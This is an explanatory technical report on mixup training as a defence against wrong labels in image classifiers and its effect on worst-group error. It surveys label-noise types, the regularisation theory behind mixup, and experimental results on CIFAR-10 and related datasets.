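# Mixup as a defence against wrong labels, and its effect on worst-group error

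## What are mixup, label noise and worst-group error?

Mixup is a technique for training classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs or written comments into classes. It trains the classifier on weighted averages of randomly chosen pairs of examples, with their labels averaged in the same proportion, rather than on the original examples. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique to remedy several weaknesses of large neural networks, one of which is that they memorise their training labels, including wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested mixup on images whose labels they had deliberately corrupted.

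Wrong labels lower a classifier's accuracy, so a method that resists them should raise it, at least on average. But a group that makes up 1% of the test data changes overall accuracy by at most one percentage point, so a classifier can misclassify every member of that group and still have high overall accuracy. We therefore have to measure accuracy on each group separately to find out whether mixup's resistance to wrong labels extends to the groups on which a model does worst.

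### Ordinary training and memorisation

A classifier f learns from n training examples, each a pair of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. A loss function ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) lies from the label. The aim is a low expected loss, or risk, over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Nobody has access to that distribution, so the standard method minimises the average loss over the training examples instead:

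(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This average is the empirical risk, and the method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A network can lower the empirical risk by finding a pattern that also holds in new data, or by memorisation, which means fitting training labels one at a time without a pattern that carries over. Large networks have enough parameters to memorise many labels. Zhang and colleagues cite a network with a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Networks of this size can fit even randomly assigned labels. When some training labels are wrong, a network that reproduces the mistakes gets a lower empirical risk than one that ignores them.

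### How mixup builds an example

Mixup draws two training examples, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), together with a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1, and forms

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label in these formulas is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for the example's class and a 0 for every other class.

In a task with three classes, cat, dog and bird, a photograph of a cat has the label (1, 0, 0) and a photograph of a dog has (0, 1, 0). Mixing them with λ = 0.7 gives the label (0.7, 0.3, 0). The images mix pixel by pixel, so where the cat photograph has a brightness of 200 and the dog photograph 100, the mixture has 170. The result looks like a double exposure in which the cat is more visible. Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which for this picture equals −0.7 ln p(cat) − 0.3 ln p(dog), where p is the probability that the network assigns to each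 class. The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the network predicts 70% cat and 30% dog. If it predicts 98% cat and 1% for each other class, the loss is about 1.40, whereas the same prediction on the unmixed cat photograph gives a loss of only 0.02.

The mixing weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric about one half. The parameter α is the mixing strength. As α approaches 0, nearly every λ is close to 0 or 1, so the mixed examples are almost the original ones and mixup reduces to ERM. At α = 1, every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Larger values of α concentrate λ around one half. The standard deviation of λ is 1/(2√(2α + 1)), which is about 0.29 at α = 1 and 0.06 at α = 32. At α = 32, almost every mixed picture is close to an even blend.

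Mixup is a form of data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the data. Most augmentation requires some knowledge of the subject, for instance that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Mixup doesn't, and it can also combine examples from different classes. Zhang and colleagues take a minibatch (the small set of examples used for one update of the network), shuffle a copy of it, and mix the two. The pairing does not depend on class or any other property. Some later variants use selected pairs. For example, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, mix examples of the same class from different domains, among other combinations.

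### Kinds of label noise

A dataset has label noise when some of its labels are wrong. The noise rate η is the probability that a label is wrong, and researchers classify noise by what that probability depends on.

Symmetric noise changes every label with the same probability, η, and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. With K classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η and changes to each wrong class with probability η/(K − 1). At η = 0.2 with ten classes, a photograph of a ship has a 2.2% chance of being labelled "frog" and the same chance of being labelled "cat". *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) uses a slightly different definition, in which the random replacement may be the true class again. With ten classes, a nominal rate of 20% then leaves 18% of the labels wrong.

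With two classes and η below one half, symmetric noise need not mislead ERM, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains. Suppose that a classifier errs on a fraction r of all inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label either when it is right and the label is wrong, or when it is wrong and the label is right. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

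(1 − r)η + r(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)r

which grows with r. The more accurate of two classifiers still has the lower expected disagreement, and with a large enough sample ERM picks a good one. A network that can memorise its training set escapes this argument, because it can match every noisy label there whatever its value of r on new data.

Class-dependent noise, also called asymmetric or class-conditional noise, has error rates that vary with the true class. For example, annotators may confuse cats with dogs much more often than cats with ships. For K classes, a K × K transition matrix records the probability that an example of each true class receives each label.

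Under instance-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label also varies between examples of the same class. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, illustrate this with a photograph of a dog that loses contrast until the fur and snout disappear and the silhouette could be a black cat. Similarly, a handwritten 4 can look like a 9 if its open top fills in. Islam and colleagues consider this kind of noise more realistic because difficult examples are mislabelled more often than easy ones.

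Group-concentrated noise is label noise that affects some groups and not others. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, study error rates that depend on both the class and a protected group, and give the example of less accurate medical diagnoses for women and for people with low incomes. In one of their constructed examples, one group has clean labels while a quarter of the other group's labels are wrong. The overall noise rate describes such data poorly. If the affected group in that example made up 5% of the data, only 1.25% of all labels would be wrong.

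In the last kind, adversarial noise, somebody picks the label changes that do the most damage, for instance by marking a certain type of abusive comment as harmless so that a filter will let it through. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) separates such attacks from independent random flips. Diochnos further distinguishes poisoning attacks, in which the adversary has a budget and chooses which examples to alter, from malicious classification noise, in which the examples are selected at random and the adversary decides only their labels.

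The harm from wrong labels depends heavily on which examples have them. Diochnos constructs a case in which a classifier must give one answer per region of the input space, and an attacker flips slightly more than half of the labels in a few regions. ERM then adopts the wrong answer throughout those regions. The attacker can therefore force an error rate of at least ε by corrupting only a little over ε/2 of the training labels. Even without an attacker, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones in a small group. In a group of 56 examples, 29 wrong labels are a majority.

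### Groups and the worst case

A group consists of the examples that share a class and an attribute. The usual illustration is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. The classes are waterbird and landbird, and the attribute is the background. Yao and colleagues list the number of training images in each of the four groups:

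| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in most training images but not in every group. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy over all groups, and worst-group error is 100% minus that figure. This classifier would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Mixup pairs images at random, so with the group sizes in the table, about 73% of the partners for a waterbird on land are landbirds on land, and about 1% are waterbirds on land.

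Worst-group error is a special case of a more general quantity, the worst-case risk. Suppose that nobody knows which distribution Q a classifier will face in use, only that Q belongs to some set 𝒬. The worst-case risk is the maximum (strictly, the supremum) of the risks over that set:

max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

where E_Q is the average under the distribution Q. Much depends on the choice of 𝒬. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very broad set can lead to overly pessimistic models, which prepare for implausible distributions. They take 𝒬 to be all mixtures of the known groups. This corresponds to subpopulation shift, in which the test data contain the same groups as the training data in other proportions.

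With that choice the maximum becomes easy to find. Let R₁, …, Rₘ be the risks on the m groups. A test population in which the groups have shares q₁, …, qₘ, adding up to 1, gives the risk

q₁R₁ + … + qₘRₘ

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight falls on the worst group, so the maximum over all mixtures is the largest of R₁, …, Rₘ. If four groups have error rates of 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%, an even mixture gives 11.75% and no mixture gives more than 30%. Sagawa and colleagues derive the equality from the fact that a linear programme attains its optimum at a vertex, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also use it in *Change is Hard*. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum is the worst-group error. It is an upper bound on the error under any change in the proportions of the groups, although the bound is loose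 if the worst group will always be rare in practice.

Subpopulation shift, as Yang and colleagues use the term, includes spurious features, unequal numbers of examples per attribute or per class, and attributes that are missing from training. Waterbirds has a spurious feature and both kinds of imbalance.

Domain shift is a different problem, in which the test data come from a source absent from training, such as a new hospital. In Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node scans that Yao and colleagues use, the training scans come from three hospitals and the test scans from another. The argument about mixtures does not apply here, because the new hospital's scans need not resemble any mixture of scans from the old ones.

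Several families of methods target these shifts directly. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) gives most weight during training to the group that currently has the highest loss, and it needs a group label for every training example. Invariance learning looks for features that work equally well in every training environment, meaning each subset of the data with its own conditions. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) and V-REx add a penalty to the loss for this purpose. Resampling draws examples of rare classes or groups more often, while reweighting multiplies their losses instead. Plain mixup doesn't use group labels, and Qiao and Low (2024) point out in *Understanding Domain Generalization* that its objective contains no explicit penalty on memorisation.

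### The datasets

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. In the training images, 95% of each class is on the matching background. In the test images, each class appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy on the rare groups. They calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data.

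CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The task is to classify hair as blond or dark, and gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 photographs show blond men, while 22,880 show blond women, 66,874 show dark-haired men and 71,629 show dark-haired women.

ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The colour predicts the class in training but is misleading in the test set. Versions of the dataset differ. Qiao and Low use two training environments, in which colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and a test set in which it agrees 10% of the time. Yao and colleagues use two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, and give 80% of each class its typical colour in training and 10% in the test set. They also flip a quarter of the labels, so the task has label noise by design.

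CivilComments is a collection of 450,000 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not, with attributes that record mentions of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The versions of this dataset also differ. Yao and colleagues train on 269,038 comments and Yang and colleagues on 148,304, so their scores are not directly comparable.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of objects and animals and no attribute labels. Experiments on it can measure how much wrong labels reduce average accuracy, but they don't give a worst-group error.

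## Why should mixing examples make wrong labels harder to memorise?

Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a ship with the label "frog". Under ERM, the network sees the same picture with the same wrong label in every epoch (one pass through the training data), so over 200 epochs, training pushes its output for that exact picture towards "frog" 200 times. The network can fit the wrong label by changing its output only in a small region around the photograph, without changing its predictions for other ships.

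With mixup, the ship gets a new random partner and a new λ each time. One mixture may be 60% ship and 40% horse, with the target 60% "frog" and 40% "horse", and the next may be 25% ship and 75% truck. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 form 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a run of 200 epochs draws about 10 million, so hardly any pair comes up twice, and any that does will have a different λ. To fit the wrong label, the network has to predict the right share of "frog" along the lines between the ship and thousands of other pictures.

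Zhang and colleagues expected networks to learn interpolations between real examples more easily than interpolations that involve random labels. They also expected a larger α to make memorisation harder, because the mixtures then lie further from the real examples. The distribution of λ supports the claim about distance. At α = 1, one mixture in ten is nearly a copy of a single image, which makes up at least 95% of it, compared with fewer than one in a million at α = 8.

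The network does occasionally receive the original ship labelled "frog", because shuffling a minibatch sometimes pairs an image with itself, and then λ makes no difference. With minibatches of 128, this happens to each image once or twice in 200 epochs.

### What mixing does to the errors in the labels

Averaging two labels reduces the random variation in the target but does not change its bias. A short calculation made for this report gives the size of both effects.

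Let y be the true one-hot label of an example and z its label under symmetric noise with K classes. If **1** stands for the vector with a 1 in every entry, the expected noisy label is

E[z] = (1 − η)y + (η/(K − 1))(**1** − y) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))y + (η/(K − 1))**1**

Now mix two such labels. Because λ and 1 − λ add up to 1, the constant term comes through unchanged:

E[λzᵢ + (1 − λ)zⱼ] = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))(λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ) + (η/(K − 1))**1**

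The noisy mixture therefore relates to the clean mixture exactly as a noisy label relates to a clean one, so mixup removes none of the bias. For symmetric noise this bias is fairly harmless, since the true class still has the largest entry in the average label as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. Other kinds of noise are worse. If annotators label 60% of cats as dogs, the average label of a cat favours "dog" both before and after mixing. The same goes for a small group where most labels are wrong.

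The variance does fall. Add up the variances of the K entries of a noisy label and call the sum V, which is 0.36 with ten classes and η = 0.2. If the errors on the two examples are independent, the mixed target has variance

(λ² + (1 − λ)²)V

Averaged over λ, the factor in front of V is 1/2 + 1/(2(2α + 1)). It equals 0.67 at α = 1 and 0.53 at α = 8, and it never drops below one half.

This reduction in variance overstates the benefit of mixing, because it assumes that annotators label the data afresh for every mixture. In a real run, the 2.5 billion pairs share the same 50,000 labels, and at η = 0.2 the same 10,000 or so are wrong in every epoch. If we average the ship's targets over all its partners at a fixed λ, the partners' errors largely cancel, but the average still gives weight λ to the ship's own wrong label, "frog".

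Mixing also shrinks the useful variation by the same factor. Clean labels and pictures differ less from one mixture to the next, so the ratio of signal to noise stays the same. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved that the linear function with the lowest squared loss on the mixtures is the ordinary least-squares fit to the original data. A wrong label therefore does as much damage to that fit with mixup as without it. Any protection mixup gives neural networks must come from its effect on nonlinear functions.

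### Mixup as a penalty on steep functions

Two groups independently worked out that effect in 2020. Both rewrote the mixup loss as a loss on individual examples plus penalties on the model's derivatives. Such penalties are a form of regularisation, used to discourage complicated functions.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, start from the fact that the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label. The loss on a mixed target is therefore λ times the loss with the first label plus 1 − λ times the loss with the second, both at the mixed input. On average it makes no difference if we pick one of the two labels at random with those probabilities and use it whole. Seen this way, each example xᵢ keeps its own label and only its input moves, part of the way towards a random training input r:

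xᵢ + (1 − λ)(r − xᵢ)

Here λ comes from a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, which puts more weight on values above one half. At α = 1, the input moves on average a third of the way towards the other picture. Training therefore applies the ship's wrong label at points well away from the ship, where it also applies other pictures' labels, and most of those differ from the wrong label.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss at the moved input by means of the derivatives at xᵢ. It gives

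mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

R₁ depends on the slope of the model in the direction of the average training input, and R₃ on its curvature. Both carry the prediction error on each example as a factor, and both can be negative. R₂ is never negative for the usual losses. With two classes and the logistic loss, it is

R₂ = (c/2n) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · E_r[(∇f(xᵢ) · (r − xᵢ))²]

where f is the score from which the model computes its probability pᵢ, ∇f is the gradient of that score, and E_r is the average over training inputs r. The constant c works out at α/(2(2α + 1)), so it grows from 0 for ERM to 1/6 at α = 1 and approaches 1/4 for large α. The expression in the inner brackets is the change in score that we would predict between xᵢ and r from the slope at xᵢ. R₂ is therefore large when the score changes steeply in the direction of other training data.

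Fitting an isolated wrong label requires that kind of steepness. The mislabelled ship has correctly labelled ships around it, so the score for "frog" must rise from a low value to a high one and fall again within a short distance. If the neighbours are twice as close, the slope doubles and its square quadruples. A correctly labelled ship doesn't need this rise. The boundary between two real classes does need a steep stretch, but steepness there lowers the loss on thousands of examples instead of one.

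R₂ measures slopes only at the training examples, but a function could be flat there and steep in between. The full mixup loss also covers the points in between. Zhang and colleagues examined such points on CIFAR-10 and found smaller gradients in a network trained with mixup than in one trained with ERM. The mixup network also less often predicted a class that belonged to neither of the two mixed images.

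Carratino and colleagues derive a similar expansion in a different way. They first prove that mixup is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on data that has been moved towards the average input and the average label, with random perturbations added. At α = 1, every input and label keeps 75% of its distance from the average, so with two balanced classes a label of 1 becomes 0.875. Because the perturbations of the inputs and labels are correlated, the slope penalty in their expansion draws the network towards the slope of a good linear fit instead of towards zero.

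The pull on the labels also keeps the slope penalty from becoming negligible. The factor p(1 − p) is only 0.01 when the network is 99% certain of "frog", so the penalty would almost vanish. At p = 0.875 the factor is 0.11, eleven times as large.

A Taylor expansion is reliable for small steps, but mixup can move an image halfway to another, so both groups compared the approximation with real mixup. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, and its training and test curves closely followed those of mixup. They had to leave out the curvature term because it made training unstable. Zhang, Deng and colleagues found close agreement for logistic regression and a two-layer network on an artificial dataset of two crescents. The expansion seems to describe small models well, but it is less certain how far it holds for large ones.

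The nearest thing to a proof about memorisation is a bound by Zhang, Deng and colleagues on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a set of functions can match labels chosen by coin flips. For generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, they show that the complexity is at most

max{(γ/ρ)^(1/4), (γ/ρ)^(1/2)} · √(d/n)

where γ is an upper limit on a quantity closely related to the mixup penalty, ρ is a constant of the data distribution, and d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Functions with a small penalty can't match random labels well when n is much larger than d. A similar bound covers two-layer networks with squared loss, provided that the mixing takes place in the hidden layer. Neither result covers a deep network trained on mixed pixels. Both also take a small penalty as given, whereas a training set full of wrong labels might lead the network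 to accept a larger one.

More recent theory has not closed this gap. In *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that mixing features helps a three-layer convolutional network learn more robust ones, but their proof assumes noisy images and correct labels.

### How mixup differs from label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older technique that softens the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. It replaces the one-hot label y with (1 − ε)y + (ε/K)**1**, so with ten classes and ε = 0.1 the labelled class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. The pull on the labels that Carratino and colleagues describe has the same form when the classes are balanced, with ε = 0.25 at α = 1 and about 0.40 at α = 8.

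The expected noisy label has this form too, so symmetric noise at rate η amounts, on average, to label smoothing with ε = ηK/(K − 1). Smoothing noisy labels would then seem to add more of the same noise. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) set out to resolve this puzzle in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*

The standard remedy for known noise does the opposite. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) introduced two loss corrections that use the noise transition matrix. Backward correction, one of the two, applies the inverse of this matrix to the losses. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, this gives the observed class a weight of 1.257 and every other class a weight of −0.029, and averaging over the label errors then recovers the clean label exactly. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) proves that under symmetric noise both corrections are forms of label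 smoothing with a negative ε.

Positive smoothing nevertheless helps. Lukasik and colleagues corrupted 20% of the training labels of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and checked the network's predictions for the mislabelled training images. Without smoothing, the network reproduced the wrong label on 17.9% of them and predicted the true class on 39.9%. With ε = 0.2, the figures were 8.3% and 53.0%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, smoothing raised test accuracy only from 70.9% to 71.6% at best, while forward correction, the other loss correction, reached 73.4%.

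Their explanation is that smoothing shrinks the model's weights. For a linear model with squared loss and centred data, they show that smoothing multiplies all the weights by 1 − ε. That result doesn't explain the experiment, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which class has the highest score. For linear models with cross-entropy, they prove that the term smoothing adds to the loss is smallest when all weights are zero. In a two-dimensional example with 5% of one class mislabelled, smoothing moved the boundary back towards its proper place.

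Smoothing has an advantage over loss correction on rare examples. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) considers an input that appears only once in training and has a wrong label. With loss correction, a network that memorises learns to reproduce the wrong label, while smoothing at least weakens it. Loss correction works better when an input appears often enough for most of its labels to be right.

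Mixup ties the softening of labels to the input, so the target is 40% "horse" only when a horse picture makes up 40% of the image. Zhang and colleagues tested mixup's components separately on CIFAR-10 with clean labels. Test error was 5.5% with ERM, between 5.2% and 5.4% with label smoothing, and 5.2% when they mixed random inputs but used only the label of the nearer image. Mixing inputs and separately smoothing the labels gave 5.0% at best, while full mixup gave 4.2%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on mixing inputs and labels together, at least when the labels are clean. With stronger weight decay, another penalty on large weights, mixup's lead over ERM shrank from 1.3 to 0.5 percentage points.

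### Why memorisation remains possible

A network can still memorise wrong labels while following the straight lines between examples that mixup favours. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a linear function with a constant term can, barring coincidences, match any labels on a training set of up to 3,073 images. Because the function is linear, it also matches every mixed target, so its squared loss under mixup is zero.

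Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied richer models in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*. They proved that, for a finite training set and a very flexible family of functions, every classifier in the family that minimises the mixup loss assigns each training example its training label with probability 1. The proof relies on the pairs in which an example is mixed with itself. In a tiny neighbourhood of a training example, mixtures of other pairs become negligible, so the example's own label determines the prediction. If no training example lies on a line between two others, one of them from a different class, the optimal classifier is also continuous at the training examples. The proof does not require the labels to be correct, so such a classifier would still call a ship a frog if that was its training label.

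Chidambaram and colleagues also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, at α = 1024, where practically every mixture is an even blend. On CIFAR-10 and two other image collections, its accuracy on the original training images came within 1% of ERM's. This rules out the idea that mixup stops a network from fitting its training examples. However, the labels were clean, so the network could have learned them from general patterns without memorising them. Zhang and colleagues also report low training error on CIFAR-10 with only even blends. On ImageNet the training error rose considerably, and they conjecture that a larger network would be less affected.

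The mixup loss itself has its minimum at perfect memorisation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, calculate this minimum for α = 1 and C equally frequent classes. Two examples come from different classes with probability (C − 1)/C, and for such a pair even a perfect prediction has an average cross-entropy of 1/2. The loss therefore cannot fall below

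(C − 1)/(2C)

which is 0.45 for ten classes. A network reaches this value only if it fits every mixed target exactly. The formula contains the number of classes and nothing about whether the labels are true, so a network that reached it on corrupted data would have fitted all the wrong labels.

Fitting the mixtures exactly is difficult in practice. Liu and colleagues point out that CIFAR-10 has far more possible pairs of examples than ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, has parameters (fewer than 30 million). This count supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because all the mixtures come from the same 50,000 examples and are far from independent.

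What mixup can do is affect how far memorisation gets before training stops. Liu and colleagues analyse the timing in a simple regression model with fixed random features, trained by gradient descent. Its distance from the correct solution has two parts, one that shrinks as the model learns the clean pattern and one that grows as it absorbs the noise. With a single parameter that starts at zero, a correct value of θ and noise of variance s², the expected squared error is

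θ²u² + s²(1 − u)²

where u falls from 1 to 0 during training. For θ = 1 and s² = 0.25, the error starts at 1, reaches its minimum of 0.20 at u = 0.2, and then rises to 0.25. The best moment to stop comes before the model has finished fitting its targets.

Liu and colleagues apply this analysis to errors that mixing itself introduces, but the algebra is the same for labels that were wrong from the start. It explains why a training method can help even though its loss is lowest at the wrong solution. The penalty on steep functions makes it plausible that a deep network memorises wrong labels later with mixup, but the algebra doesn't prove this, and only experiments with corrupted labels can measure the delay.

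## How well does mixup protect average accuracy when labels are wrong?

The first measurements come from the paper that introduced mixup. Zhang and colleagues made three copies of the CIFAR-10 training set and replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels with random ones, leaving the test labels intact. On each copy they trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, and divided the learning rate (the size of each update) by 10 after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. They compared ERM and mixup with dropout, which they regarded as the best existing defence against corrupted labels. Dropout switches off a random share p of a network's units at each update.

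| Random labels | Method | Best test error | Final test error | Training error, intact labels | Training error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ERM | 12.7% | 16.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 20% | Dropout (p = 0.7) | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 83.6% |
| 20% | Mixup (α = 8) | 5.9% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 86.3% |
| 20% | Both (α = 4, p = 0.1) | 6.2% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 85.0% |
| 50% | ERM | 18.8% | 44.6% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
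| 50% | Dropout (p = 0.8) | 14.1% | 15.5% | 12.7% | 87.0% |
| 50% | Mixup (α = 32) | 11.3% | 12.7% | 5.8% | 85.7% |
| 50% | Both (α = 8, p = 0.3) | 10.9% | 10.9% | 7.6% | 87.9% |
| 80% | ERM | 36.5% | 73.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 80% | Dropout (p = 0.8) | 30.9% | 35.1% | 29.8% | 86.4% |
| 80% | Mixup (α = 32) | 25.3% | 30.9% | 18.9% | 85.4% |
| 80% | Both (α = 8, p = 0.3) | 24.0% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 87.7% |

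At 20% label noise, mixup cut the test error at the end of training from 16.6% to 6.4%. The same network had an error of 5.6% when trained with ERM on correct labels, so mixup removed nearly all of the error that the noise had added. At the two higher noise levels, mixup cut the error from 44.6% to 12.7% and from 73.9% to 30.9%.

The last column gives the error on the random labels, which measures memorisation. An error of 0.3% means that the ERM network reproduced 99.7% of them. If the replacements came from all ten classes, a network that always predicted the true class would match a tenth of them by chance, giving an error of 90%. The mixup networks came close to that, with errors of 85% to 86%. The dropout networks memorised about as few random labels as the mixup networks but learned less from the intact ones. With 80% random labels, the dropout network misclassified 29.8% of the training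 images with intact labels, compared with 18.9% for mixup.

These results depend on strong mixing. Zhang and colleagues tried α = 1, 2, 8 and 32, and the table gives the best setting for each noise rate, which slightly favours mixup and dropout because ERM had no such setting to tune. On ImageNet with its ordinary labels, values between 0.1 and 0.4 improved on ERM, while large values led to underfitting, where the network doesn't learn the training data well. At α = 0.2, about 58% of mixtures are at least 95% one image, so wrong labels often reach the network almost unchanged. Somebody who picks α for clean data will probably get little of the protection shown in the table.

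### How much would early stopping give?

A simpler defence is early stopping, which ends training before the network has memorised the wrong labels. The column of best test errors gives the lowest test error at any epoch, which is the best result early stopping could achieve. In practice, finding that epoch exactly requires a large set of correct labels.

With 20% random labels, mixup's error was 10.2 percentage points lower than ERM's, and stopping ERM at its best epoch would have recovered 3.9 of those points. At 50%, it would have recovered 25.8 of 31.9 points, and at 80%, 37.4 of 43.0. Most of mixup's lead at high noise rates therefore comes from ERM's error rising late in training. Even so, mixup trained to the end beat ERM at its best epoch by about six points at all three noise rates.

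That last result did not hold in *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used plain mixup as a baseline for its own method. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, ERM's accuracy peaked at 83.0% and finished at 64.9%, while mixup's peaked at 84.4% and finished at 69.5%. ERM stopped at its peak would have beaten fully trained mixup by 13.5 points. *SelectMix* does not report tuning α for plain mixup, which may explain why mixup's accuracy fell so much more than in the 2017 experiments.

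*Annot-Mix* (Herde, Lührs and colleagues, 2024) tested a realistic form of early stopping, which uses a small validation set of correct labels to choose the epoch. Its method differs from plain mixup because it learns a model of each annotator's errors together with the classifier, and mixes the annotators' identities as well as the inputs and labels. One dataset was CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, with about 40% of the labels wrong. Without mixing, final accuracy was 72.7%, and early stopping with 500 validation images raised it to 81.0%. With mixing and no early stopping, accuracy reached 82.4% at α = 1 and 85.3% at α = 4. On CIFAR-100N, the equivalent for CIFAR-100, early stopping lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 58.0%, while mixing at α = 2 raised it to 65.4%. Herde and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results of early stopping to the small validation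 sets. Unlike this form of early stopping, mixing needs no correct labels, except perhaps to choose α.

### How much memorisation remains?

The 2017 experiment detects memorisation only where somebody has planted wrong labels. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) measures it in a network trained on ordinary labels. The method gives each training image a second, fixed label, drawn at random from 10,000 possibilities. An extra output layer, the random-label head, is trained to predict this label from the features that the network computes for its normal task. Errors on the random labels update only the head, so they do not train the rest of the network to learn those labels. If the head still succeeds, the features must contain enough detail to tell individual images apart. Guessing would give an accuracy of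 0.01%.

The mixup experiment used a WideResNet-16-4, a 16-layer image network with wide layers, trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. The images, the class labels and the random labels were all mixed. After training, the original images were passed through the network once more, without mixing or updating anything, to measure the share of random labels the head predicted correctly. This share fell as α rose, but memorisation was still substantial at α = 10. Without mixup, sufficiently wide networks of this type reach 100%.

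This result is compatible with the 2017 table, in which networks trained at α = 8 or more reproduced few of the random labels, because Zhang and colleagues examined the network's final answer, whereas Becker and colleagues examined the features behind it. A network can retain the details that identify a mislabelled ship and still classify it as a ship. The head measurement may also overstate the benefit of mixup, because mixing the random labels makes the head's own task harder, which could explain some of the fall in its accuracy.

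### Does the kind of label error matter?

Mixup seems to work particularly well against symmetric noise, the kind in the 2017 experiment. *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation* (Pereira, Carneiro and Cordeiro, 2022) compared 19 kinds of augmentation on a ResNet-18, using default settings for mixup. On CIFAR-10, mixup alone raised final accuracy by 3.8, 3.0 and 2.2 points at 20%, 50% and 80% symmetric noise. It gained only 0.3 points under asymmetric noise, which relabels 40% of the images in certain classes as a similar class, for example trucks as automobiles and deer as horses.

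ERM finished at 64.6% with the asymmetric errors and at 62.3% with 20% symmetric noise, so mixup had about as much lost accuracy to recover in both cases. Liu, Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a more accurate baseline. Mixup added 1.4 points under 40% asymmetric noise, where ERM finished at 80.5%, and 4.8 points under 20% symmetric noise, where ERM finished at 82.3%.

*Training Classifiers that are Universally Robust to All Label Noise Levels* (2021) also found a larger effect under symmetric noise. It suggests that a mislabelled example is sometimes mixed with a partner that carries its correct label, which partly corrects the mistake. This should happen less often when labels change only between similar classes. The arithmetic supports this, but the effect looks small because most partners offer no correction in either case. On CIFAR-10, 10% of partners are labelled "truck"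 under symmetric noise, compared with 6% if 40% of trucks are labelled as automobiles.

A more convincing reason is that mixup's penalty on steep functions works mainly against isolated wrong labels. When 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile", many neighbours of a mislabelled truck have the same wrong label. The network can then fit the errors at least partly with a smooth function, as it would fit a real pattern.

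Pereira and colleagues also found that mixup worked much better together with random cropping, which trains on a randomly chosen part of each picture. Cropping alone gave higher final accuracy than mixup alone in all four CIFAR-10 settings. Adding mixup to cropping raised final accuracy by a further 6.2, 19.0 and 21.8 points in the three settings with symmetric noise, and by 1.4 points in the one with asymmetric noise. Mixup therefore still helped more under symmetric noise, though the size of the gain varied a great deal with the rest of the training setup.

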